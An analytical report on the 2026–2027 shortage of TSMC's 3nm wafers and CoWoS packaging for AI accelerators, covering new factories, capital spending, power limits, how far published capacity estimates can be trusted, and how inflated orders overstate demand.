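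By July that growth forecast was out of date. Wei declined to give a new one because the number kept rising, and said only that growth was "stronger than what we said before". Nvidia expects its revenue to rise by about 70% in its next financial year and says the figure would be higher if it had more supply. Prices are also going up, so revenue can grow faster than the number of wafers, and neither percentage translates directly into growth in packaging. Still, both companies expect growth well above the 45% at which supply would catch up.

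The cloud companies' budgets ultimately pay for all of this. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January, Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about spending more than $50 billion in a year based on what those companies told him. He had spent three or four months talking to all of the large cloud providers. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and concluded that they were much richer than TSMC. That makes it less likely that they will run out of money in 2027, but it is weaker evidence about smaller companies that borrow to buy accelerators.

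TSMC has consistently expected the shortage to last into 2027. In January Wei said the company would have to work "extremely hard" to narrow the gap in both 2026 and 2027. In April Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether supply would still fall short in 2027, and Wei expected it to stay very tight. When Hariharan asked in July about the end of 2027, Wei said demand would be very strong until probably 2029 or 2030, but he was not sure whether there would be a dip in between. By October the company expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026.

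These statements mostly concern wafers and packaging together, so they don't directly contradict TrendForce, which forecast slight easing only for packaging. Jun He's remark in August that TSMC was "getting very close" to meeting CoWoS demand suggests that the packaging shortage could ease while the wafer shortage continues.

### The new 3nm factories

TSMC is adding 3nm capacity at four sites. 张's transcript of the October call gives the latest dates:

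| Factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| First new 3nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Additional 3nm factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second factory in Japan | 2028 |

TSMC's Arizona factory is slightly ahead of schedule. The company has finished the building and is installing the machines. It is also looking at sites in Texas, but a factory there could not ease the shortage for years.

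A new factory takes one to two years after opening to reach full production, so its opening date is a poor guide to its first-year output. Suppose each new factory's output rises steadily to 30,000 wafers a month over 18 months. If Tainan starts in April 2027 and Arizona in mid-August, together they will be making 22,500 wafers a month by the end of December, which would add 14% to a base of 165,000. But over the whole of 2027 they would make only about 84,000 wafers, or 4% of what the existing lines can make in a year.

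At 21 accelerators per wafer, 84,000 wafers would be enough for 1.8 million accelerators, compared with the 26 million that DIGITIMES expects to ship. Many of the 1.8 million would not ship until 2028, because a wafer takes months to process and its dies must then be packaged. The new factories will therefore mostly serve demand in 2028 and 2029.

Customers leaving 3nm could free far more wafers in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of 3nm output to rise from just under 60% to 86%. Even without new factories, that would raise AI's supply by 43%, from about 99,000 wafers a month to 142,000. The increase would total more than 500,000 wafers over a year, six times the output of the two new factories in the example.

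For that to happen, phone and PC chips have to move to 2nm, which requires enough 2nm capacity. TSMC expects its annual 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027, according to 张. A chart at TSMC's technology symposium showed 2nm capacity growing by around 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and in July Wei said the figure was now higher. The move to 2nm appears to have begun. TSMC's smartphone revenue rose by 10% in the third quarter of 2026, after two quarters of decline, as 2nm grew from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue.

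But phone makers will compete with AI companies for capacity again at 2nm. AMD and Microsoft have already designed accelerators for it. In the second half of 2026, TSMC planned to start volume production of A16, a related process that suits large AI chips that use a lot of power. In September DIGITIMES's *台積3/2奈米、CoWoS仍吃緊 AWS、聯發科、TPU產能配置有變* (2026) described 2nm as short of supply alongside 3nm and CoWoS. TrendForce called the crowding at 3nm short-term, and it may be right, but many of the same customers seem to be moving to 2nm.

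Converting 5nm machines is quicker than building a factory, but continued conversion will hurt TSMC's 5nm and 4nm customers unless their demand falls as new accelerators replace Blackwell.

### Has 3nm overtaken 5nm and 4nm?

TSMC's revenue seems to support TrendForce's prediction that 3nm capacity would exceed 5nm and 4nm capacity combined by the end of 2026. In the third quarter, 3nm accounted for 33% of wafer revenue, compared with 28% for 5nm and 4nm together.

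Revenue is not capacity, though, because a 3nm wafer costs more. If the 3nm price is r times the average price of a 5nm or 4nm wafer, then

3nm wafers / 5nm and 4nm wafers = (33 / 28) / r = 1.18 / r

TSMC therefore sold more 3nm wafers in the third quarter only if their price was less than 18% higher. If it was 25% higher, TSMC would have sold 6% fewer.

Some of 3nm's gain since the second quarter may also come from higher prices. A 15% price increase in July, the most that TechNode's sources expected, would by itself have raised the ratio of 3nm revenue to 5nm and 4nm revenue from 0.91 to 1.05, putting 3nm ahead. The actual ratio was 1.18, so 3nm volume must also have grown relative to 5nm and 4nm, by at least 13% if prices for those older nodes stayed the same.

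TrendForce's forecast that 3nm will pass 5nm and 4nm covers all foundries, which makes it slightly harder to fulfil because Samsung also has 4nm lines. According to Zeng, Samsung has begun using them to make base dies for HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC is moving in the direction TrendForce described, both by adding 3nm capacity and by converting existing lines. Whether 3nm passes 5nm and 4nm in December 2026 or some months later makes little difference to buyers, because part of the shift would come from machines that TSMC had moved from one node to the other.

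TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026), a news story based on a *Commercial Times* report, said TSMC might raise 3nm prices by another 5–10% in 2027. TSMC had not announced this increase, but it would be unlikely to plan one if it expected to have spare wafers.

### How much is TSMC spending?

TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from above 30% in April to slightly above 40% in July and 44% in October. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) notes that the company kept its budget for buildings and equipment at $60–64 billion in October.

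TSMC may struggle to spend that much. It spent $40.6 billion in the first three quarters: $11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion. To reach the bottom of the range, it must spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than in the third. Payments can bunch up at the end of a year, so this doesn't prove a delay, but it is consistent with TSMC's description of equipment supply as tight. It also helps explain why a company with $126 billion in cash and securities did not announce a larger budget.

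张 cites forecasts of TSMC's 2027 spending collected by Bloomberg. The average is $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. These are 21%, 37% and 45% above the midpoint of the 2026 range. TSMC said only that it was too early to give a figure, and that it would spend significantly more in 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years.

Most of TSMC's chipmaking spending in 2027 will not produce wafers that year. The 2027 supply of 3nm and 2nm wafers depends mainly on spending from 2024 to 2026, when TSMC was more cautious. Packaging capacity takes less time to add. If TSMC finds in early 2027 that CoWoS is falling behind, it can still add some capacity before the end of the year, provided that it has a building ready and equipment makers have the machines.

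Wei said in October that TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction. It plans 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. When an analyst asked him in January about power for data centres, Wei replied that he worried first about electricity in Taiwan, because without enough of it TSMC could not expand freely. Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported natural gas. During the conflict in the Middle East in April, TSMC told investors that it expected no disruption in the near term and that the government had secured gas supplies through at least May.

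### Electricity, buildings and money

The chip shortage could also ease if buyers run out of places to install more chips. An accelerator needs a finished data centre with electricity, cooling and network connections, and a shortage of any of these could limit installations more than chip supply does.

The 26 million accelerators forecast for 2027 could need 26 to 52 gigawatts of power, equivalent to 5–10% of average US electricity use, which is roughly 500 gigawatts. Anthropic's agreement with Google covers up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity, which suggests about a kilowatt per TPU, including cooling and other equipment. The higher estimate assumes that large GPUs raise the average to two kilowatts. Not all of the accelerators will be in the United States, and some will replace older machines and use their power supply.

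TSMC's customers say they have prepared for this. One cloud company told Wei it had started working on its power supply five or six years earlier. In January, it told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should not worry about anything else. TSMC checked supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling systems itself, and Wei reported "so far, so good". After the visits to American data centres later in the year, he told investors that the feedback was good and the cloud providers were well prepared.

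The cloud companies have a reason to play down the risk that electricity will run out, since a warning could lead Wei to build less. A buyer that expects a shortage wants its supplier to build as much as possible, because the supplier bears much of the cost if the factories later stand idle. TSMC's visits are better evidence, since TSMC would lose money by believing false claims. But its teams can check only the sites that exist, and a data centre that looks on schedule in October 2026 could still be waiting for a grid connection in 2027.

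Analysts were less confident than the company. In July Hariharan mentioned talk of delayed data centres and scarce power. In October Laura Chen of Citigroup listed electricity, recent funding problems, memory, substrate materials and packaging as possible constraints. She also said that lasers for data-centre networks were in tight supply, and asked how TSMC would avoid building too much if these problems left its chips unused.

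SemiAnalysis considered wafers and memory the main constraints in 2026. Buyers' behaviour supports this, since they would have little reason to pay more for early delivery or sign contracts for several years ahead if they could not power their accelerators. Memory may well hold back more accelerators than packaging does in 2027, since IDC expects the memory shortage to ease only in the second half of 2028. T-glass will also stay scarce until at least mid-2027, because Nittobo will not add capacity before then. If memory makers can supply only 30% more HBM in 2027 and each accelerator uses as much as before, a 60% increase in CoWoS capacity will leave some packaging lines idle.

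The shortage could end if chip buyers ran short of money. Nvidia has already given some large customers longer to pay, and smaller cloud companies depend on lenders who expect AI revenue to keep growing. If lenders withdrew, orders could fall within months, while TSMC's new factories would keep opening in 2027 and 2028. The shortage might then become a surplus much faster than capacity forecasts suggest, a possibility Wei called "a big disaster" for TSMC.

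Scarce electricity would reduce orders more selectively. A data centre with a fixed power supply earns the most from chips that do the most work per watt, which are generally the newest. TSMC says A14, the node it plans for 2028, will use 25–30% less power than 2nm at the same speed, so the same electricity could run 33–43% more chips of otherwise identical design. A cloud company short of power would probably cancel its orders for older accelerators first and keep its orders for 3nm and 2nm chips.

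## How far can the capacity figures be trusted?

Every forecast of CoWoS supply for 2027 starts from an estimate of TSMC's 2026 capacity, which the company does not publish. In November 2023, a Taiwanese news site reported that capacity would reach 35,000 wafers a month in 2024. TSMC did not comment, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023). Ten months later, Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, joked that he had left the numbers out of his slides because customers complained so often about the shortage, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Plans Rapid CoWoS Expansion Through 2026 in Response to Client Demand* (2024).

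### Counting machines and chips

Outsiders mostly start their estimates of TSMC's capacity from the machines it plans to buy. TSMC tells equipment makers what it will need, and some of this information reaches reporters and bank analysts. In March 2024 the Taiwanese financial news site MoneyDJ learned of new orders for delivery in the fourth quarter, following earlier orders in April, June and October 2023. It concluded that capacity could pass 40,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, compared with the 35,000 the market expected, according to TrendForce (2024).

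Wafer capacity is hard to estimate from a count of machines because a bonder places dies one at a time, so its output in wafers depends on how many dies go on each wafer. A wafer of 21 H100 packages, with seven parts each, needs 147 placements. A wafer with nine larger packages of ten parts each needs only 90, so the same bonder could process 63% more of these wafers at the same speed. An analyst who still used the H100 rate for them would underestimate capacity.

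In July 2026, DIGITIMES's supply-chain sources judged from the size and construction progress of TSMC's new plants that the company's packaging plans had not changed. But the size of a plant sets only an upper limit on output. Actual output also depends on how many machines TSMC has installed.

Epoch AI also estimates CoWoS use from customers' chip output. Its estimates imply that Nvidia used about 187,000 wafers in 2024 and 377,000 in 2025. JPMorgan's figure for 2024 is close, at 192,000. These figures are for wafers used, and TSMC may have been able to process more. Epoch AI relies partly on TrendForce and DIGITIMES for its capacity figures.

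Estimates of 3nm output are easier to check because TSMC publishes each node's share of wafer revenue. Epoch AI divides the 3nm revenue by an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer, which gives 400,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000.

The same method works for 2026. The earlier figure of $12 billion for 3nm revenue in the second quarter was too high because it included 3nm's share of packaging and other services. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's figure for wafers alone is 87% of the figure calculated with those services included. Taking 87% of $12 billion gives about $10.5 billion. At $21,000 a wafer, which allows for a 5% price rise, TSMC sold about 167,000 wafers a month, within the range of 160,000 to 175,000 that TechNode's sources gave for capacity.

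The CoWoS figures can only be checked more roughly. TSMC said in October 2024 that advanced packaging brought in about 7–9% of its revenue, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024). TSMC's revenue was about $90 billion that year, so packaging brought in about $6.3–8.1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI accelerators spent $4.0 billion of this on CoWoS. If TSMC had sold them twice as much, almost nothing would be left for its other packaging work, such as phone processors. A twofold error is therefore unlikely, but an error of 20% could easily go unnoticed.

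### What TrendForce discloses

In a three-paragraph description of its research method, TrendForce says it collects first-hand data from electronics brands, the manufacturers that build for them, and leading suppliers. Its analysts combine this with secondary sources in their own models and use the results for price histories and forecasts. TrendForce does not name the suppliers, give margins of error, or explain how it converts equipment orders into wafer figures. The April release does not describe a method.

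Epoch AI publishes much more about its method. According to its *FAQ*, it runs its model 10,000 times with different plausible inputs and gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. It trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones, because a quarterly figure also depends on guesses about when each chip was in the factory. Publishing the method lets readers find the weakest assumption, though the estimate may still be wrong.

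The October 2024 story that doubling CoWoS capacity would not be enough came from TrendForce's news desk, not its analysts. It summarised TSMC's earnings call and a MoneyDJ report. *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient*, btarunr's repost of the story on the TechPowerUp forum, had a headline ending in "TrendForce", which made MoneyDJ's forecasts look like TrendForce's own.

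Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they repeat one another. Several estimates for the end of 2026 fall between 120,000 and 130,000 wafers a month, but AsiaAI.FYI was translating a Taiwanese news site and TrendForce's news desk was citing a newspaper. If both figures originally came from the same equipment maker, they count as one estimate.

### Disagreements that come from definitions

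An analyst note from early 2025, which momoM (2025) reposted on an investors' forum, gives TSMC's CoWoS capacity as 625,000 wafers for 2025 and 68,000 a month by year-end. Twelve months at 68,000 would be 816,000, so one of the numbers looks wrong.

Both can be right. TSMC started the year at 36,000 wafers a month, according to the same note. If capacity rose steadily, the average was 52,000, and

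12 × (36,000 + 68,000) / 2 = 624,000

An anonymous repost is a weak source, but Epoch AI's year-end figures give a similar total of 645,000.

Mixing a full year's capacity with the year-end monthly rate can badly distort a company's share. Nvidia's 377,000 wafers are 58% of what TSMC could process in 2025, but 45% of what it could process in twelve months at the year-end rate of 70,000 a month.

Growth rates also depend on the measure. Weng forecast in DIGITIMES's *Global CoWoS and CoWoS-like packaging capacity demand to surge 113% on year* that demand would more than double in 2025, while TrendForce's analysts expected TSMC's capacity to "nearly double" by the end of that year. In Epoch AI's figures, monthly capacity grew by 87% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, while total capacity for the year grew by 107%, because capacity had been so low at the start of 2024.

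Weng also counts more companies than MoneyDJ. She expected TSMC to reach more than 65,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and ASE and Amkor to reach 17,000 between them. The industry total of 82,000 is close to MoneyDJ's forecast of 80,000, but MoneyDJ's figure covers only TSMC. For TSMC alone, the two forecasts differed by up to 15,000 wafers a month.

Capacity figures also differ in which technologies they cover. In May 2026 TSMC forecast growth of more than 80% a year through 2027. TrendForce's news desk applied this rate to CoWoS, while Focus Taiwan applied it to CoWoS and SoIC together. TrendForce's paid report covers all 2.5D packaging, which is harder to measure. Intel's EMIB has no interposer, so anyone who counts the industry's capacity in interposer wafers must leave EMIB out or invent a conversion.

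Even the date can be unclear. AsiaAI.FYI writes that TSMC plans to double its capacity to 260,000 wafers a month "by 2028". TSMC would have to double its capacity in one year if that means the start of 2028, or grow it by 41% a year over two years if it means the end.

Some disagreements may reflect uncertainty in the estimates rather than different definitions. Epoch AI has published two figures for the share of CoWoS capacity that the same four designers used in 2025, more than 90% and about 87%. The share would be 94% if capacity were at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for each year-end and 81% if it were at the top, so the difference between the two figures is well within the uncertainty.

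### How the forecasts of 2024 turned out

In May 2024 TSMC planned to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% a year until at least 2026. Shilov (2024) calculated in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* that this would more than quadruple capacity from its 2023 level. Starting from 14,500 wafers a month in 2023, capacity would reach at least 59,000 by the end of 2026. By October TSMC was promising to double capacity in both 2024 and 2025, which would bring it to 58,000 by the end of 2025.

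The table compares this plan with other forecasts from 2024. SemiMedia reported TrendForce's forecast, and TechPowerUp relayed the lower forecast for 2026 from the trade site Data Center Dynamics.

| Forecast from 2024 | For the end of | Wafers per month | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoneyDJ, March | 2024 | Over 40,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Weng | 2025 | Over 65,000 | 65,000–80,000 |
| TrendForce's analysts | 2025 | 75,000–80,000 | 65,000–80,000 |
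| MoneyDJ, October | 2025 | 80,000 | 65,000–80,000 |
| TSMC's plan, May | 2026 | Over 59,000 | 90,000–140,000 |
| Data Center Dynamics, October | 2026 | At least 80,000 | 90,000–140,000 |
| MoneyDJ, October | 2026 | 140,000–150,000 | 90,000–140,000 |

Forecasts made about a year ahead were fairly accurate. Forecasts for 2026 ranged from 59,000 to 150,000, although the two lowest were minimums, so they were not strictly wrong. MoneyDJ's sources first expected 100,000 to 120,000 for 2026, then raised the figure because of urgent orders. Most later estimates were slightly closer to the original range.

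This test is lenient because the last column contains estimates rather than measurements. TrendForce's analysts forecast 75,000 to 80,000 for the end of 2025, and in December 2025 its news desk cited a newspaper report with the same range. The forecast may have been accurate, or the newspaper's source may have been repeating it.

TSMC's prediction that demand would still exceed supply after capacity had doubled twice is harder to judge. It held for CoWoS-L, but CoWoS-S was easier to get for part of 2025.

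The uncertainty about capacity at the end of 2026 is also larger than the shortage. TechSoda put the shortage at about 10%, while estimates of capacity run from 90,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. If demand was 137,500, TSMC had a small surplus at the top of that range, but at the bottom demand exceeded capacity by more than 50%. A forecaster who overestimates capacity may overestimate demand too, so a percentage from one source is safer than a gap calculated from two.

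### Orders that overstate demand

In a shortage, buyers have good reasons to order more than they need. Suppose TSMC can make 100 wafers, customers need 120, and each customer receives the same percentage of its order, 83%. Next time they all order 20% more to make up the difference, so orders rise to 144 and each customer receives 69%. After another round, orders reach 173.

Customers still need only 120, which is 20% above capacity, but their orders are 73% above it. If TSMC expands to 120, customers no longer have to exaggerate, and orders can fall by 31% without anyone needing fewer chips. A supplier that had built for 173 would have idle machines.

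Strictly, double ordering means placing the same order with two suppliers and later cancelling one. For instance, a chip designer could reserve packaging at both TSMC and a contractor. Binding contracts and prepayments discourage this, so Nvidia's purchase commitments are better evidence of demand than a forecast it can withdraw without penalty.

Orders can overlap even when everyone is honest. Suppose a cloud company wants a million accelerators and asks two designers for offers. If each expects to win most of the business and reserves parts for 700,000, TSMC sees demand for 1.4 million.

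TSMC's C.C. Wei made a point in July 2026 that applies here: what customers each say truthfully about their demand is "not a truth" when added together. He blamed ambition rather than dishonesty, saying that chief executives have to be aggressive, and admitted that his own judgement of demand "might not be correct".

TSMC's checks on data centre buildings, locations and racks are a sensible way to detect overlapping orders, because two designers cannot fill the same rack. The checks work less well for data centres that nobody has started to build, which matters because TSMC has to plan its factories years ahead.

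Equipment makers' forecasts can overlap in the same way. In July 2026, Chen reported fears that makers waiting for TSMC's orders would undercut one another to win them. If several makers counted on the same order, adding up their forecasts would overstate TSMC's expansion.

### The order cuts of early 2025

In January 2025 AMD and Broadcom were reportedly giving up CoWoS-S capacity they had booked, because demand was slowing. Nvidia was moving orders from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Faces Order Cut Fears* (2025). SemiWiki reported that Ming-Tsung Cheng, an analyst at the investment bank Nomura, expected Nvidia to cut CoWoS-S orders at TSMC and the foundry UMC by as much as 80%. He cited the end of the Hopper generation and weak demand for two smaller Blackwell products.

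According to TrendForce, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that demand for CoWoS had fallen, and Wei reaffirmed TSMC's expansion. By late February the reports had reversed, and TrendForce (2025) relayed a newspaper story that orders were surging and that Nvidia had secured more than 70% of CoWoS-L capacity for the year.

The note that momoM reposted in March helps to reconcile these stories:

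| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers for 2025 | Earlier plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CoWoS-L | 390,000 | 387,000 |
| Total | 450,000 | 397,000 |

The cut of 50,000 CoWoS-S wafers matches Nomura's figure, and Epoch AI's later estimate of 377,000 wafers for the year is much closer to the revised plan than to the original. Nomura was apparently right about the cut. But CoWoS-L orders hardly changed, and even the reduced total was about twice what Nvidia had used in 2024, so investors who took the cut as a sign that demand for AI chips was falling were wrong.

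### Who gains from a story of scarcity?

TrendForce sells foundry data through its *Membership Plans*, and this data is more valuable in a shortage because buyers have little reason to pay for it when every factory has spare capacity. TrendForce would lose customers if its numbers were often wrong, but a headline about an "arms race" attracts more customers than a cautious one.

Equipment makers benefit when investors expect large orders. MoneyDJ's October 2024 story predicted strong growth for at least two to three years and named two Taiwanese suppliers of CoWoS equipment, Scientech and GPTC. Banks earn fees when clients trade, so they can profit from reports of cuts as well as shortages. Nvidia gains if customers believe they must order early.

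TSMC has reasons both to stress the shortage and to play it down, because scarcity supports its prices and justifies its spending but also sends customers to Intel. Its statements have suited their audiences. Wei stressed the packaging shortage to investors in July, while Jun He was more reassuring at an industry summit in August, in a remark reported by TrendForce.

These interests are a reason to prefer numbers that companies are held accountable for in their financial statements, though they don't prove any figure wrong. Auditors check TSMC's and Nvidia's annual statements, while quarterly results usually get a lighter review.

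| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| TSMC's total revenue and capital spending | Company accounts |
| Nvidia's inventory and supply commitments | Company accounts |
| 3nm's share of TSMC's wafer revenue | TSMC's statement to investors |
| Number of 3nm wafers | Reported revenue divided by an estimated price |
| CoWoS capacity | Equipment orders, suppliers and analysts |
| Unmet demand for CoWoS | One estimate subtracted from another |

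Estimates can also be checked against company accounts. Epoch AI divided the $1.9 billion of H20 stock that Nvidia wrote off in 2025 by its estimated production cost per chip and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports. This supports Epoch AI's cost estimates, but not the trade-press figures it uses for CoWoS capacity.

Packaging figures would be easier to check if TSMC reported packaging separately. On the July call, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs suggested that it do this for capital spending, but Wei continued to give only the combined figure.
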